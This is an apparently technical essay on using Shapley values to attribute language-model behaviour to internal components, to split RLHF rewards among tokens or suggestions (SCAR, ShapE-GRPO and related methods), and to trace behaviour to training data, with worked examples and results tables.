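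The Shapley value gives credit to both components, but symmetry requires equal scores for a perfect backup and its primary, even though the backup did nothing in the normal run. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A score that flags both is useful for disabling a dangerous ability, which requires removing both components. But an equal split would mislead someone who wants to know how the model produced a particular answer. McGrath and colleagues raise the same question of responsibility and leave it open.

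Researchers can shift the credit to the primary by changing the coalition value. If they hold every other component's output at its normal value instead of letting it respond, the backup stays inactive. If they also hold a rescaling step fixed, the contributions add up, and each component's Shapley value equals its direct effect. However, this gives almost no credit to early layers, which mostly affect the answer through later ones.

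Later layers also counteract earlier ones when no part of the model has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly undo each other's changes in five of the seven model families they studied. If one layer adds 1 to a score and the next removes 0.3 of it, their Shapley values are 0.85 and −0.15. The second layer gets only half of the −0.3 it contributes in the full model, because Shapley values average over both orders and the layer has nothing to remove when it is added first.

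### What replaces the missing activation

An activation is the output of a component on a particular input. Researchers can replace it with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input, which is called resampling. The choice of replacement can change how components rank, just as the choice of baseline can change how input features rank.

Suppose three attention heads contribute separately to the score of an answer. Head A adds 3 on every prompt. Head B outputs 2 on the current prompt, but across prompts its output is equally often 2 and −2, and the next layer treats negative values as 0. Head C adds 1.5 on the current prompt and 0 on average. There are no interactions, so these are both the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores:

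| Replacement | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | **3** | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Resampled, averaged over prompts | 0 | 1 | **1.5** |

Each replacement ranks a different head first. Replacing with zero gives Head A credit for a constant that carries no information about this prompt. Replacing with the average gives Head B full credit, even though Head B's average output, 0, never occurs. Resampling uses only outputs that occur, but half the time it replaces Head B's 2 with another 2.

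Ghorbani and Zou used the average because zeros would change the typical level of the signal reaching later layers. McGrath and colleagues resampled from 15 other prompts, which on average removed the ablated layer's direct effect. They recommend a fairly large sample because the results varied so much between replacements.

Resampling from a carefully chosen prompt gives the scores a clearer meaning. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that call for different answers, so the scores explain why the model gave one answer instead of the other. The players are the three inputs to an attention head. The query and key determine which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the value determines what it takes from them. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values are exact.

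### Paths, backups and lists of scores

Many behaviours depend on components that work in sequence. For example, one attention head may detect that a name occurs twice, and a later head may use that information to avoid repeating the name. Interpretability researchers call such a set of connected components a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, argues that describing features in isolation doesn't explain behaviour that components produce together across layers.

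The efficiency axiom requires Shapley shares to add up to the total, which can understate the effect of removing one attention head from a path. If an answer worth 1 needs four heads in a row, each gets 1/4, even though removing any one of them eliminates the answer. Leave-one-out gives each head 1, which correctly describes the effect of each removal. The Shapley shares also depend on how finely researchers divide the path. If they replace one head with its three inputs, and the answer needs all three, there are six players with 1/6 each, so that head's total rises from 1/4 to 1/2. *Circuit Fingerprints* avoids this by first measuring a head's total importance and then dividing that total among its three inputs.

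*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied ten heads from a known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and measured whether the heads in each of the 45 pairs mostly complemented or duplicated each other. The same head complemented a later head more strongly than any other pair did (0.193) and duplicated an earlier head more strongly than any other pair did (−0.226). A single score for this head would combine its role in a sequence with its role as a substitute for another head.

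Additivity causes a different problem when researchers average over prompts. It guarantees that a component's score for a set of prompts is the average of its scores for each prompt, but the model may not handle all the prompts the same way. If the model uses one head for half the prompts and another head for the rest, each head scores 1/2, just as if every prompt needed both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that existing methods can merge distinct mechanisms into one circuit in this way, even when the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well. It proposes grouping prompts that appear to use the same mechanism before combining their scores. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that even paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit a standard method finds.

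A better choice of players can make the scores more informative. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features, many of which people can recognize as concepts. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of these features simply add up. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features at one layer and fitted one number per feature to the results. They then used these numbers to rank subsets that were not used for fitting.

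Across 18 combinations of models and simple tasks, rankings predicted from the effects of single features had an average correlation of 0.978 with the actual rankings. Adding terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.996. Single effects were therefore enough for most purposes on these tasks, and giving each feature a Shapley value would probably lose little information. Single effects were much less adequate when Ma and colleagues used features to steer a model's answers to difficult exam questions, where the correlation was 0.587 with single effects alone and 0.779 with pairs added.

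The good results on simple tasks seem to depend partly on the learned features themselves. When Ma and colleagues described the same activations with random combinations of the features, the effects of single features left more of the variation unexplained in all 18 cases, rising in one case from about 2% to 12%. Removing only half of each feature's contribution usually made the effects more additive, which suggests that complete ablation creates some of the interactions. The tested features all came from one layer, though, so none could act as a later backup for another or as the next step in a path.

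## Does splitting a reward among tokens improve training?

Developers can also use Shapley values while training a language model, by splitting the reward for a response among the pieces of text in it. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a response, a reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the token choices in the response more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. If a summary makes one good point and one false claim, the single score doesn't distinguish between them.

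The simplest algorithms change the language model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens, and $G_t$ is the credit for choosing that token. With a single score $r(x,y)$, every token gets $G_t = r(x,y)$. This is correct on average, because a token that tends to raise the score will turn up more often in high-scoring responses. But it is noisy, since each token's credit also depends on all the other tokens, and the noise gets worse as responses get longer. Ideally, splitting the reward would reduce the noise without changing what the model learns to do.

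### How SCAR pays for each piece of text

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, split the reward using Shapley values. SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) does the following for each finished response:

1. Divide the response into units, which are the players. These are single tokens in short responses, phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones.
2. For each coalition $S$, keep the units in $S$ where they are, replace the others with blank spaces, and use the reward model's score as $v(S)$. Set $v(\emptyset) = 0$.
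3. Calculate each unit's credit. SCAR uses Owen values, which treat groups of units as blocks and need only about $N^2$ scores for $N$ units instead of $2^N$.
4. Pay each unit's credit at its last token.

The reward at token $t$ is then

$$R_t = R_t^{\text{KL}} + \alpha\,\phi_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[t = T]\;r(x,y).$$

The first term is a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model. The second is the credit $\phi_t$ of a unit that ends at $t$, or 0 if none does. The third adds the rest of the original reward at the final token, $T$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary RLHF, and setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces the single reward completely with the split. Cao and colleagues used 1 for summaries and 0.8 for their other two tasks.

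In one example from the SCAR paper, a model has to continue a film review positively. It writes that some scenes were "disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". Of the total reward of 10, SCAR gives 4.0 to "moving" and 2.2 to "powerful", while the words about disturbing scenes get negative credit.

These scores depend on how the reward model treats text full of gaps, although it learned from complete responses.

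### Higher rewards, with unstable baselines

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with ordinary RLHF, an equal split among all tokens, and attention-based credit. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced attention-based credit, which splits the reward in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. These weights determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. The method takes almost no extra computation because the reward model calculates the weights anyway. But the weights are never negative, so a bad phrase in a good response still gets positive credit. In the film review, the method gave most of the credit to the final full stop.

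There were three tasks. GPT-2 small wrote positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts, and OpenLLaMA-7B followed instructions, both with reward models trained on human preferences. All of the methods used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that also trains a value function to predict future reward from the text so far. The table shows the average test rewards over five training runs, as Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, reports them:

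| Task | Single reward | Equal split | Attention-based | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | **9.27** |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | **4.35** |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | **7.31** |

SCAR came first in every task, and its lead was largest for summaries. On film reviews, its lead over attention-based credit is uncertain because that method's result was 8.48 ± 1.60.

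This table conflicts with the earlier results of Chan and colleagues. They found that an equal split did worse than the single reward for film reviews (6.60 against 7.21) and better for instructions (6.44 against 5.78). Cao and colleagues found the opposite on both tasks, even though the two groups used the same code for them. Chan and colleagues averaged rewards during training and Cao and colleagues measured them afterwards, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, if the ranking of the baselines can reverse between studies, a lead of half a point isn't strong evidence for a method.

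A higher reward also doesn't guarantee a better response. The reward model for summaries agreed with only about 74% of human preferences in its validation data, so a language model could raise its score without writing better summaries. Cao and colleagues therefore had other language models judge 1,000 responses from each of two tasks:

| Task | SCAR preferred to single reward | SCAR preferred to attention-based |
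|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Instructions | 56.3% | 54.9% |

With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the random choice of responses probably doesn't explain these results. But they suggest that the reward exaggerates some differences. Attention-based credit raised the reward for summaries from 1.60 to 2.85, yet SCAR won almost as often against it as against the single reward.

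Part of the benefit probably comes from giving rewards throughout the response, however they are split. When Chan and colleagues had GPT-2 write longer film reviews, of up to 160 tokens, ordinary RLHF became unstable and often lost a good policy it had already reached. Training stayed stable when the reward was split equally among the tokens, even though an equal split contains no information about which tokens were good.

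SCAR also needs many more reward-model scores than the other methods. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as the players and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, although Cao and colleagues could run the token version only once. In another comparison of single runs, SCAR with phrases reached a higher reward than the baselines for the same GPU time, but SCAR with tokens reached a lower reward than attention-based credit.

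### A guarantee that an equal split also satisfies

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR preserves the optimal policy, meaning that a language model is optimal under SCAR's rewards if and only if it is optimal under the original ones. Leaving aside the penalty term, which is the same in both cases, the proof takes one line. By efficiency, the credits add up to $r(x,y)$, so the total reward for a response is

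$$\alpha\,r(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,r(x,y) = r(x,y).$$

Since every response earns the same total as before, every language model has the same expected reward as before.

The proof doesn't use symmetry, the null player axiom or additivity, so the same guarantee holds for an equal split, a random split or one that gives the whole reward to the first token. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Shapley values to any other split that adds up to the full reward. It also doesn't imply that training will go well, since an equal split did worse than the single reward on instructions.

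Even efficiency needs care, because Shapley values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ rather than $v(N)$. Cao and colleagues set $v(\emptyset)$ to 0, but a reward model may give blank text a different score. Suppose a response has four units and a score of 6, and blank text scores −4. If $v(\emptyset) = -4$, the credits add up to 10. Setting $v(\emptyset)$ to 0 makes them add up to 6, but it also takes 1 from every unit, because each unit enters first in a quarter of the orders and adds 4 less when it does. A filler phrase that never changes the reward model's score then gets −1 instead of 0.

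Using the real score of blank text would fix this, and the extra 4 would be harmless if it were the same for every response to a prompt. But SCAR puts blanks in every missing position, so the blank text's score could depend on the response's length. The total would then include a length bonus or penalty that wasn't in the original reward, which could change the optimal policy.

### Why redundant text can earn credit

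The theorem is about total rewards, but when PPO and similar algorithms update a token, they count only the rewards from that token onwards. This normally helps, because a choice can't change rewards the model has already received, so including them would only add noise. With SCAR it can go wrong, because the credit for an early token depends on later tokens.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reward is 1 if at least one of them is good. This is the OR game from the section on interactions, with a bad token counting as an absent player. Suppose also that the first token is already good:

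| Second token | Total reward | Credit of first token | Credit of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second token doesn't change the total reward. But a good second token gets a credit of 1/2 and a bad one gets 0, so the algorithm makes the good one more likely. The good second token also halves the first token's credit, but the algorithm doesn't count that loss because it falls on an earlier token.

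To see the effect on the update, let the probability of a good second token be $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average update to $\theta$ is

$$p(1-p)\,(G_{\text{good}} - G_{\text{bad}}).$$

With total rewards, this is $p(1-p)(1-1) = 0$. With only the second token's credit, it is $p(1-p)/2$, which is always positive, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. PPO's value function doesn't correct this, because it subtracts the same prediction from both credits. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the difference between the credits falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

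Training can even lower the model's reward. If a good second token also carries a penalty of 0.2, perhaps because it makes the response repetitive, the total reward when both tokens are good falls from 1 to 0.8. By additivity, the whole penalty goes to the second token, whose credit falls from 0.5 to 0.3. That credit is still positive, so the algorithm reinforces a token that makes the response worse.

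The opposite error occurs when tokens earn a reward only in combination. For example, if the reward is 1 only when both tokens are good, and the first one is, then a good second token raises the total by 1 but gets a credit of 1/2, so the update has the right direction but half the right size. Both errors occur because the second token's credit includes only half of the joint dividend.

An equal split doesn't reward redundancy in this example, because the second token gets 1/2 whether it is good or bad. A different solution is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It pays for each token according to the change in a potential $\Phi$, which depends only on the text so far. If $\Phi$ equals $r(x,y)$ once the response is complete, the rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to

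$$r(x,y) - \Phi(x, y_{<t}).$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on token $t$, so ignoring earlier rewards causes no bias. A natural choice for $\Phi$ is the expected final reward given the text so far. In the example, that expectation is 1 after a good first token, so a redundant second token gets 0 credit. The two tokens play the same role in the OR game but get unequal credit, which violates symmetry. The unequal credit seems right here, because the model chooses the second token when the first is already in place.

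Cao and colleagues cite this theory, but SCAR's credits don't have the required form because they depend on the finished response. The same problem affects the proof for attention-based credit, where $\Phi$ contains the final reward and the final attention weights. Chan and colleagues treat the rest of the response as determined by the text so far. That would be true if the language model always produced its most likely token, but during training it samples tokens at random. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025), which also uses attention to split rewards, openly gives up the potential-based form and accepts weaker guarantees to get a more general method.

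SCAR's high test rewards suggest that the bias did not outweigh the benefits in those three tasks. The penalty for moving away from the original model also limits how much redundancy the language model can add. Training the same model with and without the earlier rewards would show how much the bias matters.

### What happens when the credits have to be positive

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, also split the reward using SHAP scores for tokens, but they first convert the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1:

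$$w_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}.$$

Each token then gets $w_i$ times the total reward. The weights come from softmax, which keeps the ranking of the scores but discards their signs. A token with a SHAP score of 0 gets a positive fraction of the reward, so the final credits no longer satisfy the null player axiom.

The result is worse when the total reward is negative. Suppose three tokens have SHAP scores of −2, 0 and 1, which add up to −1:

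| Token | SHAP score | Fraction after softmax | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −2 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Helpful | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The helpful token gets the largest penalty and the harmful token gets the smallest. This may have been uncommon in the experiments, where average test rewards were between 4 and 7, but the formula would be a poor choice for a reward model that often gives negative scores.

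Koo and colleagues combined the SHAP credits with the single reward and with credits from other methods. One of these was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly masked text. They chose the weights by Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. It tried 25 sets of weights, trained the language model briefly with each, and used the results to decide what to try next. These are the results for OpenLLaMA-7B on helpfulness data:

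| Source of credit | Average test reward | Preferred to the model before RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| SHAP, searched weights | 5.99 | 55.8% |
| LIME, searched weights | 6.26 | **57.6%** |
| SHAP and LIME, searched weights | **6.58** | 56.3% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched weights | 5.74 | 51.0% |

SHAP credits alone didn't raise the reward, although a language model judge preferred the resulting responses more often. On a second dataset, SHAP credits raised the average reward slightly, from 4.35 to 4.46, but lowered the preference rate from 57.6% to 53.8%. Combining SHAP and LIME did best on both measures on this dataset, with a reward of 4.51 and a preference rate of 64.8%.

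The last row of the table gives a reason to be cautious about the highest reward. Adding attention lowered the reward from 6.58 to 5.74, although it should not have hurt, because the search could have given attention a weight of 0. Koo and colleagues think that 25 trials were too few for the larger search. If so, failures of the search can matter more than the differences between sources of credit, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether Shapley values are the best source.

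They also argue that their method preserves the optimal policy because it is a form of potential-based shaping. The fractions add up to 1, so the total reward is unchanged, but each fraction depends on the finished text, as SCAR's credits do.

### Splitting a reward among suggestions

A Shapley split is easier to justify when a response consists of separate suggestions. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that offers several suggestions, such as films or pieces of code, and the user picks the best. The reward for the set is the highest rating among them.

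The starting point is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It assigns the result to every token in the response. If a response contains suggestions rated 5, 4 and 3, and the reward is the highest rating, 5, the algorithm reinforces the worst suggestion as strongly as the best.

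ShapE-GRPO makes the suggestions the players. The coalition value is the highest rating in the coalition, and the Shapley values can be worked out by dividing the top rating into layers:

| Part of the rating | Suggestions that reach it | Rated 5 | Rated 4 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | Two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | One | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | | **2.5** | **1.5** | **1** |

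For $K$ suggestions with ratings $R_1 \geq R_2 \geq \dots \geq R_K$, and with $R_{K+1} = 0$, the general formula is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{k=j}^{K} \frac{R_k - R_{k+1}}{k}.$$

To derive it, let $U_k(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains at least one of the top $k$ suggestions and 0 otherwise. The highest rating in $S$ is then

$$v(S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - R_{k+1})\,U_k(S).$$

In the game $U_k$, the top $k$ suggestions are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get $1/k$ each. The others are null players and get 0. Additivity then lets us add up the layers. The calculation takes at most about $K^2$ operations and needs no extra ratings.

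ShapE-GRPO multiplies each Shapley value by $K$, so the three suggestions get 7.5, 4.5 and 3, which average to the original reward of 5. If the average reward in the group is 4.5, their differences from it are +3, 0 and −1.5. GRPO would give every suggestion +0.5. Any explanation that comes with the suggestions keeps the original reward.

Ai and colleagues argue that suggestions suit the Shapley value better than tokens do, because swapping two suggestions leaves the reward unchanged, while swapping two tokens changes the meaning. This isn't a strong objection to SCAR, because SCAR never moves a token and the axioms don't require players to have interchangeable roles. A better reason to prefer suggestions is that every coalition of them makes sense, whereas a sentence missing half its words may not.

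They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with four suggestions per response. They also tried a winner-takes-all rule that rewards only the best suggestion:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Winner takes all | ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of papers (0 to 1) | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | **0.672** |
| Code problems solved | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | **0.510** |
| Film ratings, with user's history | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | **4.141** |
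| Film ratings, without history | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | **3.821** |

ShapE-GRPO did best in all four tasks. With users' histories, it reached its final level after about 160 training steps, compared with 240 for GRPO. Some of the gains are small given the size of the tests, though. ShapE-GRPO solved 18 more of the 400 code problems than GRPO did, and the summaries came from only 100 papers. It would also help to compare ShapE-GRPO with a rule that rewards each suggestion by its own rating, because GRPO uses only the highest rating and some of the gain may come simply from using the others.

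Ai and colleagues show that, if the suggestions have equal lengths, all the tokens' credits add up to the same total as in GRPO, and they conclude that the method adds no bias. But the updates can differ even when the totals are equal, as the two-token example showed, and the same problem with redundancy can occur here.

One of their examples is a traveller who wants to visit places near Seattle. Suppose 70% of users would enjoy only national parks and 30% would enjoy only a factory tour, and the model can't tell which kind of user it is talking to. It makes two suggestions, and the first is a park. The reward is 1 if the user likes at least one suggestion.

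| Second suggestion | Satisfied users | Its average reward in GRPO | Its average reward in ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another park | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Factory tour | 100% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A second park helps nobody, but it gets half of the credit from each user who likes parks, and multiplying by $K = 2$ turns that half into 1. The factory tour gets 2 from each user who likes it, but fewer users do. ShapE-GRPO therefore favours the second park here, while GRPO favours the tour. The Shapley split favours the tour only when fewer than two thirds of users prefer parks. GRPO's shared reward is noisier but right on average, while the Shapley split reduces the noise but introduces bias.

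The film task without histories is similar, since the model doesn't know what each user likes. ShapE-GRPO still did better than GRPO there, so the lower noise may have mattered more than the bias.

### When only the final answer gets a score

For mathematics and programming, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes this as a major change in how developers train language models. The change makes dividing credit among tokens harder, because a solution to a difficult competition problem can exceed 30,000 tokens and still get a single reward of 0 or 1.

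SCAR can't help with this kind of reward. Suppose a correct solution has nine reasoning steps followed by an answer, and each of the ten is a player. The program checks only the answer, so a coalition is worth 1 if it includes the answer and 0 otherwise. The nine steps are null players, so they get 0 credit and the answer gets 1. SCAR then gives the whole reward at the end, as ordinary training does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rewards based only on final answers.

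The reasoning matters because it affects which answer the model writes next, so a useful coalition value has to let the model continue. Cao and colleagues say that $v(S)$ would ideally be the expected reward when the units in $S$ stay fixed and the language model rewrites the rest. This would take far more computation than filling the gaps with blanks, and a model that writes from left to right isn't well suited to filling gaps in the middle.

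A simpler approach considers only the beginnings of a response. VinePPO, one of the methods in the survey, stops at a point in the solution, samples several continuations and checks their answers. If six of eight continuations are correct, the text so far has an estimated value of 0.75. If the value was 0.25 before the latest step, that step gets a credit of 0.5. Apart from sampling error, these credits are potential-based, so a step that repeats an earlier success earns nothing. VinePPO needs many samples because every point needs its own continuations. SPO, a related method, needs fewer because it values whole segments of reasoning instead of single tokens.

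SPRO, another method in the survey, uses leave-one-out, which removes one step and estimates how much less likely the correct answer becomes. Its developers reported 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO, but leave-one-out gives two steps zero credit each if either alone would have been enough. Zhang advises against ranking these methods by their published results, because the experiments used different models, tasks and amounts of computation.

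*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) takes a newer approach, giving the value function information that the language model doesn't have. The value function sees the correct answer and other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, which should make it easier to judge whether a partial solution is on the right track. Developers can provide the answer because they need the value function only during training, when they already know it. The estimates became more accurate with more attempts, but with diminishing returns. The error was roughly proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −0.16, so doubling the number of attempts reduces the error by only about 10%.

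## Can Shapley values trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

If a language model flatters its users or gives dangerous advice, its developers may want to know which training examples taught it to. Data Shapley makes the training examples the players. Ghorbani and Zou introduced it in 2019, as did Jia and colleagues in a separate paper. The coalition value is

$$v(S) = \text{Perf}(\mathcal{A}(S)),$$

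where $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is the model that a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces from the examples in $S$, and Perf measures that model's performance on test examples. To study harmful behaviour, a researcher could use the share of harmful answers instead.

Computing exact scores requires a separate training run for every coalition of training examples, which is impractical for all but tiny datasets. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but adding 10,000 examples one at a time in a single random order still takes 10,000 runs.

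Even with unlimited computing power, Data Shapley scores would describe the training procedure rather than any one model. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so the same data can produce different models. If one run produces a model that flatters users and another produces one that doesn't, each example gets the same score for both. The scores are fine for deciding which data to buy for future models, but they can't explain why a particular model flatters users.

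*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreeShap, which reduces the computation by replacing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) with kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new text from its similarity to labelled training texts. FreeShap calculates all the similarities once, from the gradients of the original model, and reuses them for every coalition. The scores therefore describe the regression, which only approximates the fine-tuned model.

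The FreeShap paper also argues that Shapley values are less likely than leave-one-out scores to change sign when the rest of the dataset changes. Its theorem compares only upper bounds on the probability of a wrong sign, so it doesn't prove which probability is lower, but Shapley values also did better in its experiments.

### Scoring a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by treating each step of one run as a separate game. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, assumes that the model learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step $t$, SGD takes a small batch of examples $\mathcal{B}_t$ and changes the model's parameters $w_t$ in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error, on that batch:

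$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, G_{\mathcal{B}_t}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For any set of examples $S$, $G_S$ is the sum of their gradients $g_z = \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. The players are the examples in the batch. The coalition value is the drop in loss on a test example $z'$ if only the examples in $S$ contribute to the step:

$$v_t(S) = \ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_t - \eta_t\, G_S,\; z').$$

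(The paper uses the opposite sign, so helpful examples score negative in its formulas.)

An example's In-Run score is the sum of its Shapley values over all training steps. By additivity, this sum is its Shapley value in the game $v = \sum_t v_t$, and by efficiency, the scores of all the examples add up to the total drop in loss. An example outside the batch is a null player at that step, so it scores zero there. The game depends on the batches actually used, so the scores are specific to that run.

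A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 coalitions, far too many to evaluate at every step. Wang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion instead. If $g'$ is the gradient of the loss on the test example, then

$$v_t(S) \approx \eta_t\, g' \cdot G_S - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, G_S^{\top} H_t\, G_S,$$

where the matrix $H_t$ describes the curvature of the test loss. Keeping only the first term gives

$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \eta_t\, g' \cdot g_z.$$

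A training example gets a positive score at a step if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the test example's gradient, so learning from the training example also reduces the loss on the test example.

Storing a separate gradient for every example would be slow. But in a simple layer, each gradient is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and an error signal $b$ that training sends back through the network. The dot product of two gradients is therefore $(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)$, and ordinary training already calculates each $a$ and $b$. Scoring this way took hardly longer than normal training with only the first-order term, and about twice as long with both terms.

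### How much work do the axioms do?

To first order, an example adds $\eta_t\, g' \cdot g_z$ to the value of a step, regardless of which other examples are included. The game is therefore additive, so leave-one-out within the step and every other semivalue give the same score as the Shapley value. This score also equals TracIn-Ideal, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present their result as a new interpretation of TracIn-Ideal. But they also argue for the Shapley value by saying that other attribution methods lack its unique justification. That argument doesn't favour the Shapley value at first order, where many rules give the same result. Their faster calculation is probably the more important contribution, since the practical version of TracIn used only a few saved checkpoints and the network's last layer.

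The second-order term brings back interactions between pairs of examples in the same batch:

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t\, g' \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H_t\, G_{\mathcal{B}_t}.$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which starts at 0, and the loss on the test example is $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. A batch contains two identical examples with the same loss, and the learning rate is 0.5. Either copy alone moves $w$ to 0.5 and cuts the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125. Together they move $w$ to 1 and cut the test loss to 0.

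| Score | Each copy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second order | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out within the step | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The first-order scores count some of the improvement twice. The second-order scores are exact here because the loss is quadratic, and they add up to the actual drop of 0.5. Even at second order, the Banzhaf value would give the same scores as the Shapley value, because both rules give each example in a pair half of the pair's joint dividend. The difference between the two rules' axioms affects the scores only when three or more examples interact.

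### What would happen without the data?

In-Run scores vary the coalition of examples within each training step, but every step starts from the parameters the real run had reached. The scores therefore don't estimate what a model trained without a given example would do.

If the two copies are in separate batches, the first moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5 and the second moves it from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Copy | In-Run score | Rise in final loss if training omits it | Data Shapley with retraining |
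|---|---|---|---|
| Used first | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| Used second | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.234 |

The copy used first gets four times the In-Run score, but omitting it would do no more harm than omitting the other, because training on the remaining copy would then start from 0 and produce most of the same improvement. The second-order term doesn't fix this, since it covers only examples in the same batch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the term divides value among similar examples in the training set, but with their batches of 16, most copies would never be in the same batch.

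*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) uses a formula that follows the effect of an omission through the rest of training. If the run leaves out $z$ at step $s$, the final test loss rises by approximately

$$\eta_s \nabla \ell(w_T, z')^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(w_s, z),$$

where $H_k$ is now the curvature of the training loss at step $k$. In the example, the bracket equals 0.5, because the later step closes half of the gap that the missing copy leaves. First-order In-Run scores leave out the bracket and use the test gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end.

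Formulas like this are approximations. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked them by rerunning training with one example left out of one step. The standard formula assumes SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam or AdamW, which rescale the update to each parameter using past gradients. For Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation between the estimates and the rerun results was 0.16 to 0.33 with the SGD formula and 0.28 to 0.67 with a version for AdamW. The estimates were most accurate at low learning rates. In tests on small image networks, they were also more accurate when few training steps remained.

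The optimizer matters for In-Run scores too. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, compared scores with the actual effects of single Adam steps. The correlation was 0.84 for the SGD version and above 0.99 for their Adam version. They also estimated Data Shapley by retraining with each optimizer, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimizer, which is very plausible, but the 0.06 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two estimates for the same optimizer agree.

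### The GPT-2 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their method by training GPT-2 small on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. For random coalitions within a batch, the first-order approximation of $v_t(S)$ was usually off by less than 10% and the second-order one by less than 4%. These errors were measured against an SGD step, but the actual training used AdamW.

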